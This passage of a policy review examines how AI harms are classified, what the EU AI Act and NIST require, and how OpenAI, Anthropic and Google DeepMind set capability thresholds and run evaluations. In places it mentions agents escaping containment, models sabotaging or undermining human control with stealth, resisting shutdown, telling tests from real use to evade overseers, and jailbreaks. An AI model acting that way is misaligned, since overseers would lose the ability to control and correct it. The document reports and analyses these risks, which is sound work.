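- Intent: whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal (or unclear).
- Timing: before deployment, after it, or both (or unclear).

Frameworks attribute 42% of the coded risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%. These figures reflect what the frameworks discuss and don't show how much harm occurs.

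These axes don't record whether the system worked. A chatbot's wrong drug dose counts as "AI, unintentional, post-deployment". The erratic shifts that scheduling software gave Starbucks workers get the same label if the coder attributes them to the software, even though the software did what managers wanted.

Slattery and colleagues also sort risks by subject, into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", includes both dangerous capabilities and a lack of capability or robustness. A more capable model might have more dangerous capabilities but fewer problems with capability or robustness, so a single score for the domain could stay flat even if both changed a lot.

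The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's legal summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes malfunctions as cases where systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters. The category covers reliability challenges and loss of control. Loss of control requires a capable system, as the agents that escaped their containment showed, so readers who take "malfunction" to mean a breakdown might wrongly expect better models to be less prone to it.

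The systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy, can come from systems that work. The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI and drops bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition included.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) explicitly includes harm from working systems in its definition of an AI incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, or series of events, in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. "Use" includes misuse, intentional or not, and uses outside the system's intended purposes. "Development" covers harm that happens before anyone uses the system, such as copyright infringement during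 training, which occurs whether or not the finished system works.

The OECD definition includes harm from success but does not by itself separate it from harm from failure, so the distinction depends on what people report. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for reports, seven of them mandatory, and a taxonomy of possible links between a system and an incident. One of the four sources for the criteria was the OECD's portal on product recalls, which deals with faulty products.

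The definition of an incident also affects how many are counted. Perset and Aranda classify events that could plausibly have led to harm, including near misses, as hazards. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that "did or could have caused harm" as incidents. Two registers could therefore record the same events in a year and report different numbers of incidents.

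The table applies these schemes to three harms. One is a fraud in which a criminal clones a finance director's voice and phones an employee, who transfers money. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists fraud with AI-generated audio among the misuse cases that Bengio and colleagues describe. Most of the other placements in the table are inferences from the schemes' definitions.

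| Scheme | Wrong dose from a chatbot | Voice-clone fraud | Starbucks schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | Misuse | Neither; structural if competition drove it |
| Slattery and colleagues, causes | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Human, intentional, post-deployment | AI or human, unintentional, post-deployment |
| Slattery and colleagues, domains | Misinformation | Malicious actors and misuse | Socioeconomic harm |
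| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction | Malicious use | Nearest to systemic risk, but too specialised a system to be in scope |
| Perset and Aranda | Incident, through malfunction | Incident, through use | Incident, through use, if workers lost money or legal rights |

The fraud is easy to classify under all the schemes because somebody committed it. But it also depended on a convincing cloned voice, and none of these labels indicates that a better voice model would make the fraud more likely to succeed.

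### Six mechanisms of harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) starts from events recorded in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 harmful events and near misses. Hoffmann is a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

CSET researchers had already studied more than 200 of these incidents in depth. For each one they traced the "chain of harm", the series of events from the system's deployment to the harm, and required a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Hoffmann found six recurring mechanisms in these chains. She then tested the categories on a random sample of 200 incidents, because the original sample was not random and the database had grown by over half since the work began in 2023.

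She divides the mechanisms mainly by intent. The intentional ones are harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a working system causes harm as a side effect of where people deploy it. The table regroups these mechanisms by failure and success.

| Mechanism | Failure or success | An example Hoffmann gives |
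|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Success | Apps that make nude images of real people without their consent |
| Misuse | Success, though a safeguard may have failed | Trolls report minority creators' posts en masse so that TikTok's moderation system removes them |
| Attacks on AI systems | Mixed | Users trick ChatGPT into explaining how to commit crimes |
| AI failures | Failure | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculates disabled people's hours of home care |
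| Failures of human oversight | Mixed | Staff accept the results of faulty voice-recognition software |
| Integration harm | Success | Scheduling software gives Starbucks workers erratic hours |

Attacks can cause harm through a system's success or its failure, because they can exploit its abilities or break them. A jailbreak exploits a capability that works, whereas researchers who found a way to make a Tesla veer into oncoming traffic made the car fail at driving.

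Human oversight can fail whether an AI system works well or badly. In the voice-recognition case, both the software and the human review failed. The testing organisation ETS used the software to catch people who sat English tests for others, and over three years it flagged 97% of the recordings. ETS required two staff members to agree before invalidating a result, yet they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas. NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, is a less clear case. Doctors fear losing their licences if they appear to over-prescribe, so they rely heavily on the score, and patients with a legitimate need struggle to get medicine. This pressure could cause harm even if the scores were usually right.

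AI failure was the most common mechanism in the random sample, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. In another count, Hoffmann could not tell whether 48 incidents were harm by design or misuse, because outsiders rarely know which model somebody used or why its developer built it. Voice-clone fraud would often fall into this group, since it is misuse if the criminal used an ordinary voice generator but harm by design if someone built the tool for fraud.

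The difference matters for deciding whether to act against the developer or the user, but much less for separating failure from success, because in both cases the system gave somebody the harmful result they wanted. So harm from success probably played a part in at least 48 incidents, or 24% of the sample, not counting the confirmed cases of design and misuse or any integration harm. This 24% can overlap with the 44.5% for AI failure, since one incident can involve several mechanisms. Hoffmann also finds that most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms, but these include integration harm as well as failures, so most incidents did not necessarily come from failures.

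### When a working system does not fit its setting

Integration harm is damage that systems do "even when they function as intended" (Hoffmann), because people have deployed them in unsuitable settings.

The Starbucks software assigned shifts from forecasts of store traffic and often changed them at short notice, so workers struggled to plan their finances or their lives outside work. Hoffmann thinks Starbucks neglected its workers' needs but probably did not set out to hurt them. When the evidence about intent is unclear, she assumes the harm was unintentional, so she classifies some borderline cases as integration harm rather than harm by design. Better traffic forecasts would not have fixed the schedules, and might have made them more erratic by matching shifts more closely to demand.

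In 2016, Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire from sound. A 2024 evaluation found that over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the number before deployment. Officers were slower to set out for 911 calls, arrived later and were less likely to arrest anyone. Most of this harm fell on people reporting other emergencies, so a test of how accurately the system detects gunshots would not measure it.

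The ShotSpotter case is less clear than the Starbucks one because Hoffmann does not report how many of the alerts were false. If many were, a more accurate system would have freed officers to answer calls, and part of the harm came from failure. If most alerts were correct, a system that detected more gunfire would have slowed the police even further.

Hoffmann notes that performance standards can reduce AI failures, and that security practices can reduce misuse and attacks but do nothing about integration harm. She recommends that deployers assess the likely effects of each use in advance and consult the people it would affect.

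### A different pattern in generative AI

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 reported incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC. For each one, the paper records who was harmed, how they were harmed and every contributing factor.

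They started with Raji and colleagues' list of engineering failures to classify causes, but had to add new categories because so many incidents arose from the way people used the systems. They found causes related to use in 301 incidents, to development and evaluation in 118, to design (mostly the collection and use of training data) in 112, and to release in nine. Some incidents are in more than one of these groups.

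The most common cause was malicious use, with 198 incidents, or about 40%. Hallucination was a cause in 56, or 11%. Another 80 incidents involved undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as substituting AI-generated work for an artist's. When lawyers submitted false citations to a court, Li and colleagues recorded both hallucination and improper use, because the model had invented the citations and the lawyers had not checked them.

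The term "sociotechnical failure modes" covers any way that a system, its creators, its users or the surrounding society causes harm, including malicious use. Harm from a convincing voice clone therefore falls under a failure mode even though the voice generator worked perfectly.

Most of the incidents harmed people who had not chosen to interact with the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Among people who had chosen to interact with it, hallucination was the most frequent cause of harm. A developer that relied on its users' complaints would therefore hear about hallucinations more readily than about fraud.

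The contrast with Hoffmann's sample is large, but her categories are different and cover every kind of AI. Li and colleagues also contrast their results with a 2024 analysis of 639 AI incidents by Velázquez and colleagues, in which most harms were not malicious and most fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible, though they acknowledge that journalists may over-report deepfakes and that companies have little reason to publicise problems found in development. When they could not tell whether harm had occurred, they coded the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they assumed that the advice was wrong.

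The figures also do not prove that the most capable models cause most of this harm. When Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make non-consensual nude images, it was based on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. The tool had to produce believable pictures, but cheap and unrestricted access may have mattered more than further improvements in quality.

### What past incidents can establish

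Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. She cites the many incidents involving single-purpose systems, and warns that policies which use computing power to predict danger will miss such incidents.

Her cases support the claim that a system can do serious harm without being very capable. The database contains at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest caused by faulty facial recognition. The Arkansas algorithm made errors affecting more than 19% of the people in its programme, and neither the state agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. She did not calculate a correlation between capability and harm, a broader claim that would require a capability score for each system and an estimate of how many people use each kind of system.

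The database relies on journalism, which favours striking stories. Hoffmann suspects that it over-represents misuse, especially of generative AI, and under-represents integration harm. Correcting for this would probably add more ordinary, specialised systems, which would strengthen her conclusion. The other main limitation she identifies is that the database leaves out diffuse harms that rarely appear as single events, such as students' overreliance on AI or the effect of AI companions on relationships. Many of those harms involve capable general-purpose models, so including them could weaken her conclusion.

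Automated collection still depends on the press. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that examines about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The process adds articles to an event for only four days. Early reports can get the cause wrong, as they did with the Uber crash, so a record based on them could list a vision failure when the actual problem was a disabled brake.

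Even a complete record of the past could not rank rare catastrophes against everyday harms. A simple way to compare them is

expected loss per year = chance per year × loss if it happens

Suppose an AI-assisted attack has a 1% chance each year and would kill a million people. The expected loss is 10,000 deaths a year, but the chance of no such attack in five years is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Suppose also that ordinary failures cause 50 reported incidents and 100 deaths a year. After five years, an incident database would probably contain 250 failures and no attacks, although the expected loss from attacks was 100 times greater.

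The empty record would be just as unsurprising if the annual chance of an attack were one in a million, which would make the expected loss one death a year. We cannot tell from incident counts which figure is closer to the truth. The chance may also rise as models improve, so earlier years are a poor guide to it. Counting how often experts mention a risk does not help either, because Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk was.

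Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting choice as an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. They had to rely on capability tests because incident records would have provided evidence only after an attack.

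The recorded failures are serious, however uncertain the chance of a catastrophe. People have already lost their liberty or their home care because systems did not work. Many of those systems are small and specialised, so a safety programme that tested only the most advanced models would not examine them.

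## What laws, standards and company frameworks ask to be measured

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers specialised systems and the most advanced general models in separate chapters. A company selling a specialised system mainly has to show that it makes few errors, while a company with an advanced general model has to find out how much harm the model could do by working well.

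### Accuracy duties that do not apply yet

The Act classifies specialised systems by use. A system is "high-risk" if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it does certain jobs in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit, policing or public benefits. A European version of the Arkansas home-care algorithm would probably count as high-risk, even if its software were simple, because it would determine how much help disabled people get.

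Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Cybersecurity includes resisting outsiders who tamper with the training data or craft inputs that cause mistakes. The Act sets no minimum score, but the company must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use.

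Article 15 protects against system failure. Suppose a welfare office's system detects old overpayments, correct to the cent, and the office recovers each one in full from the next month's benefit. The system could satisfy Article 15 even if families missed their rent as a result. Article 9 might catch the problem because it requires the company to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Article 27 requires public bodies and some other users to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. Neither article provides a metric, so an auditor will find accuracy easier to check.

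None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amendments postpone sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles. The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* says the EU postponed them because it wants technical standards and support in place before enforcement begins.

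The amendments kept the Act's risk-based approach, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they also extend the legal basis on which companies may process personal data to detect bias, which makes this kind of error easier to measure.

### Bans that accuracy cannot lift

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain AI practices since February 2025. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use it to predict from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime. With narrow exceptions, police may not run live facial recognition in public places. These bans depend on what a system is used for, so a company cannot escape them by proving that its system is accurate. "A Mulching Proposal",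 a satire by Keyes and colleagues, mocked audits that never questioned a system's purpose.

The bans address harms from both failure and success. The Act's preamble criticises emotion recognition as unreliable and scientifically doubtful, which is a concern about failure, but it also mentions the unequal power of employer and worker. Better technology would reduce the unreliability but worsen the power imbalance. Another ban covers manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, so a product that manipulates more effectively is more likely to be banned.

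Orrick reports that the Omnibus added new prohibited categories. A separate duty to label AI-generated content in machine-readable form took effect on 2 December 2026, after a delay that Loyens & Loeff describe. Labels are most useful when a fake is good enough to fool people, so this duty also addresses harm from AI system success.

### Duties that grow with capability

Among general-purpose models, the Act places the heaviest duties on those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A systemic risk is one that is specific to such capabilities, can spread at scale, and has a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or its foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic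 arithmetic steps). The Commission can also use benchmarks to decide whether a model qualifies, so a better score can bring a company more duties.

Article 55 lists those duties. The company must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Unlike the high-risk rules, these duties have applied since August 2025.

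The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. As in the OECD's definition, an incident can qualify even if the system did not malfunction.

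Companies can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with Article 55. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must define risk tiers by what a model can do and test with enough effort to bring out its full ability. The Code also lists hallucination, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance among the tendencies that can be sources of systemic risk, so a company could not meet the Code's requirements with capability tests alone.

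### The American lists

The main federal guidance in the United States is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary. It names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

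NIST treats the first as the base for the others, and defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. It defines safety separately, saying that under defined conditions the system should not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. This is close to Leveson's idea of a hazard, because it refers to the state of the world and does not require the system to have failed. An organisation that followed the whole framework would therefore look for both kinds of harm, but NIST leaves it to choose the measurements.

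NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. Its list of 12 risks includes confabulation (NIST's term for false content that a system states with confidence) and easier access to information or design capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer that stopped its model from confabulating about chemistry would reduce the first risk and could increase the second.

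The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The list did not include confabulation or weapons information, but removing references to misinformation would affect the profile's separate entry on information integrity.

### Thresholds at three companies

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's framework calls for stronger safeguards. Several developers publish these thresholds, usually in terms of uplift. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources available to them.

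OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical one creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented route to it. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. The two on chemical and biological weapons are often called CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (novel weapons), though the policy itself doesn't use these labels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has critical capability levels for severe harm and, since April 2026, tracked capability levels for significant but less severe harm.

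| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | High: gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known chemical or biological threats | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Critical level: gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale; includes nuclear and radiological threats |
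| Novel weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help | CB-2: replaces the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No threshold | Critical level: gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
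| Automated AI research | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. Critical: fully automates the research | Could replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Critical levels: has substantially accelerated AI progress; can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
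| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Exploratory critical level: can substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale |
| Acting against its operators | No threshold, but under study | People rely on it heavily, and it has enough access, autonomy and stealth to make disastrous sabotage plausible | Tracked level: stealthy and aware enough of its situation that the company cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control |

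These thresholds all describe skills, so a model cannot cross any of them by making mistakes. This is true even of the last row, which deals with a system going against its operators' wishes.

Measured uplift depends on what a model is compared with. OpenAI compares a novice's results with those from the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With an old baseline, a model doesn't look harmless merely because its rivals already give the same dangerous help. The companies consider the current market later, when they decide how much safeguarding is enough.

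The thresholds for AI research need the most arithmetic. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical is an improvement the size of the step from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's second test is a doubling of the rate of progress, and its policy works through an example. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is

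3 × 3 = 9

Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means making that gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate. The speed-up must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold needs tighter security during development. In the biological and cyber categories, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches High in the cyber category needs protection against misalignment as well, before large-scale use inside the company. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

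OpenAI first applied the Critical rule to GPT-6 Astra, and did not treat the rule as a ban on release. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, prompted partly by a separate incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. Two days later the company released the model broadly, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened.

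Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the external release of a model that reaches a critical level. Low-risk releases, such as a trial with a few trusted testers, are exempt. The levels for AI research also require a safety case for high-risk use inside the company. Each level has a recommended standard of security against theft of the model, and the highest standard is for full automation of AI research. Tracked levels call for an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case.

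Anthropic's policy is less strict about what must happen. Until February 2026, it committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

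For CB-1, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its protections, which include classifiers that screen conversations, controlled exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. For CB-2, it plans to extend protections at least that strong to more uses and to advise governments on detecting such threats early. For automated AI research, it would pursue ambitious security projects, fully log critical AI development work, and systematically test the model's behaviour. For models that cross this last threshold, Anthropic commits to delaying its work if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk and it has not.

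Capability evaluations establish whether a model has crossed a threshold and needs safeguards. Once it has, the companies need evidence that the safeguards are good enough, which error metrics help to provide. OpenAI, for example, has to identify a way to measure each safeguard's efficacy and set a level for it to reach. In practice this means counting failures, such as harmful requests that the model fails to refuse or attacks that monitoring misses.

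Outside critics have found the second step weaker than the first. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, calls the High standard for safeguards "super vague" and says nobody can tell what level of assurance would be enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Both criticisms are fair, judging by the frameworks' texts. The thresholds are also imprecise, since phrases such as "meaningful assistance" and "severe scale" leave a lot to the judgement of the people applying them.

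### Thresholds that move

A company can also change a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold once applied to any AI that could give threat actors significant help. It now applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers the company's August 2026 Risk Report. According to the article, the Risk Report concludes that Anthropic's models may give relevant threat actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

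The new definition is more exact. A model meets it if it would let a team design and deploy a weapon from start to finish when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The team might have, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic (2026) says it made the change in May to better track "the threat model of concern".

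That may well be true, since saving an expert team some time is different from removing its main obstacle. But the change of definition also raised the threshold, and the possible significant uplift found in August could plausibly have met the old one. Readers who compared only the verdicts before and after May could wrongly conclude that the models had stayed below the same threshold.

Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July. It intends the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. Under the July version, the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress steady. This choice is defensible, but it makes the result depend on an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. The Next Web reports that the company's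 clearest evaluations no longer register gains, and that Anthropic considers its research significantly faster thanks to Claude but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic now lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of any Risk Report, and requires one if a report covers a model past the research threshold and omits information that matters to the overall assessment. The Next Web notes that the Trust had not requested a review at the time of the August report.

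### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion until April 2025, when the company chose to address it through its Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse after release. Fortune (2025) reported this change and also that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms that the rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards, judges that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the adjustment, and remains more protective than the rival.

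OpenAI dropped persuasion because it believes that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks do not meet its framework's criteria. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A campaign that slowly shifted many people's opinions could do great damage without causing thousands of deaths or any sudden event. OpenAI excluded persuasion because of how it defines severe harm, so the decision is not evidence that its models are bad at persuasion.

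Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and introduced its level for harmful manipulation. The company accepts part of OpenAI's reasoning, citing the slower pace of such harm and the possibility of social defences as reasons to limit security costs, but it still considers the capability worth testing. A study described by Google DeepMind (2026) measured how well AI manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it.

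OpenAI brought manipulation back into its documents in May 2026, when it published a second framework to meet its legal obligations. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, with three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It has no tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing a model before release. This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign's success depends on accounts, audiences and timing that a laboratory cannot easily reproduce. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has started, and without a threshold, no test result would oblige OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards beforehand.

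The second framework also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It must comply with both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and European law. An attack that killed 200 people would count as severe under this framework but not under the *Preparedness Framework*.

Anthropic's thresholds also leave out some harms, including cyberattacks and manipulation. The policy focuses on the catastrophic risks Anthropic prioritizes, and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. Any one company's list omits many of the harms from AI system success.

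### Safety outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to making models safe one by one, because whether an output is dangerous usually depends on context that the model does not have. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks people into giving away passwords or money. A model asked to write a persuasive message from a bank or an employer may produce ordinary text. The danger comes from the link somebody adds and the people they send it to. They conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model, for example in email filters and web browsers.

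The objection applies to capability thresholds as well as to refusal training. A threshold describes what a model can do, but harm also depends on who has access to the model, what tools they connect to it and what protections their targets have. For example, Anthropic had classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but they were off for 133 million conversations, the contractor chats in The Next Web's headline. Testing the model's knowledge of biology could not have revealed that the classifiers were off.

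Thresholds also don't cover less powerful systems used in badly chosen settings. The algorithm that cut home care in Arkansas and the software that gave Starbucks workers erratic shifts would both fall far below every level in the table, so a company could sell such products while fully following its framework.

Defenders of thresholds can answer the first part of the objection by pointing to severity. Phishing is common, but each attack does limited damage, and email companies can improve their filters after seeing what gets through. An engineered epidemic might leave no time to learn. OpenAI makes this argument in a footnote, where it calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks but says that new risks may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. It also requires a tracked harm to be immediate or irremediable, which selects the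 cases where defences improved by trial and error would come too late.

That is a good reason to test before release, but some defences are better placed outside the model. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which helps regardless of which model a customer has used. The severity argument also requires a reason to believe the harm is possible, or a company could use it to justify any precaution. OpenAI's first criterion, a plausible causal path to severe harm, is meant to provide that reason.

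The frameworks partly address the objection. Google DeepMind considers the scale of a release, the safeguards on rival models and the record of past misuse when it judges the remaining risk. OpenAI reassesses a model after a significant change in the conditions of its use, such as the release of its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). Both companies assess the model's capability first and consider the setting afterwards.

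The severity argument does not apply to the less powerful systems, whose harms have already happened. Europe's rules for those systems, the high-risk provisions, include the accuracy duty in Article 15 and do not take effect until December 2027.

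## Capability evaluations, where a higher score means more danger

Developers use capability evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and a higher score means more danger. For example, a model that correctly answers 80% of a set of questions about weapons development is more dangerous than one that answers 20%. A company that hopes to release a model without expensive safeguards therefore has a reason to want it to score low.

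### What a model can do and what it tends to do

By 2023, developers already tested their models for bias, truthfulness and toxic language. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed two more kinds of test, aimed at harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could cause such harm, and alignment evaluations test whether it is inclined to, for example by checking whether it resists being shut down or pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it.

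"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities, including skill at cyberattacks, deception, persuasion and acquiring weapons. A few, such as the ability to tell a test from real use, would mainly help a misaligned model evade its overseers. A model doesn't need every skill itself to cause harm, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing one.

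"Model evaluation for extreme risks" gives a rule of thumb: treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". A capability evaluation therefore deliberately ignores how well the model behaves. This is pessimistic, since most users would not attempt extreme harm, but good behaviour can break down. Somebody may find a jailbreak, or steal the model and retrain it, and the capability will still be there. To release such a model, a developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance from alignment evaluations that the model will behave as intended.

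Capability and alignment are not always easy to separate. Shevlane and colleagues count resistance to malicious users as a matter of alignment, but a model that is inclined to refuse such users can still be tricked into helping them, which looks more like a lack of skill.

These evaluations leave out models that do important tasks incompetently, because ordinary tests of accuracy and robustness already cover those failures. They also leave out structural risks, which depend heavily on the world outside the model.

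### From a threat to a decision

A capability evaluation usually has five steps. The biological weapon example below comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which describes how a developer could argue that its systems will not cause a catastrophe.

1. **Threat model.** Testers describe who might do the harm and how. In the example, a terrorist asks a chatbot for a detailed guide to making a biological weapon.
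2. **Proxy task.** Testing the real act would be dangerous, so testers substitute a safe task that calls for some of the same ability. Here the model has to score above 50% on a set of questions about weapons development.
3. **Elicitation.** Testers try to bring out the model's full ability with careful prompts, tools and extra training. They often use a "helpful-only" variant, a version with little or no training to refuse, because a refusal could otherwise pass for ignorance.
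4. **Comparison with a threshold.** The score is a number and the threshold is usually a description in words, so somebody has to judge whether one amounts to the other.
5. **Decision.** The company trains further, adds safeguards, restricts access, or holds the model back.

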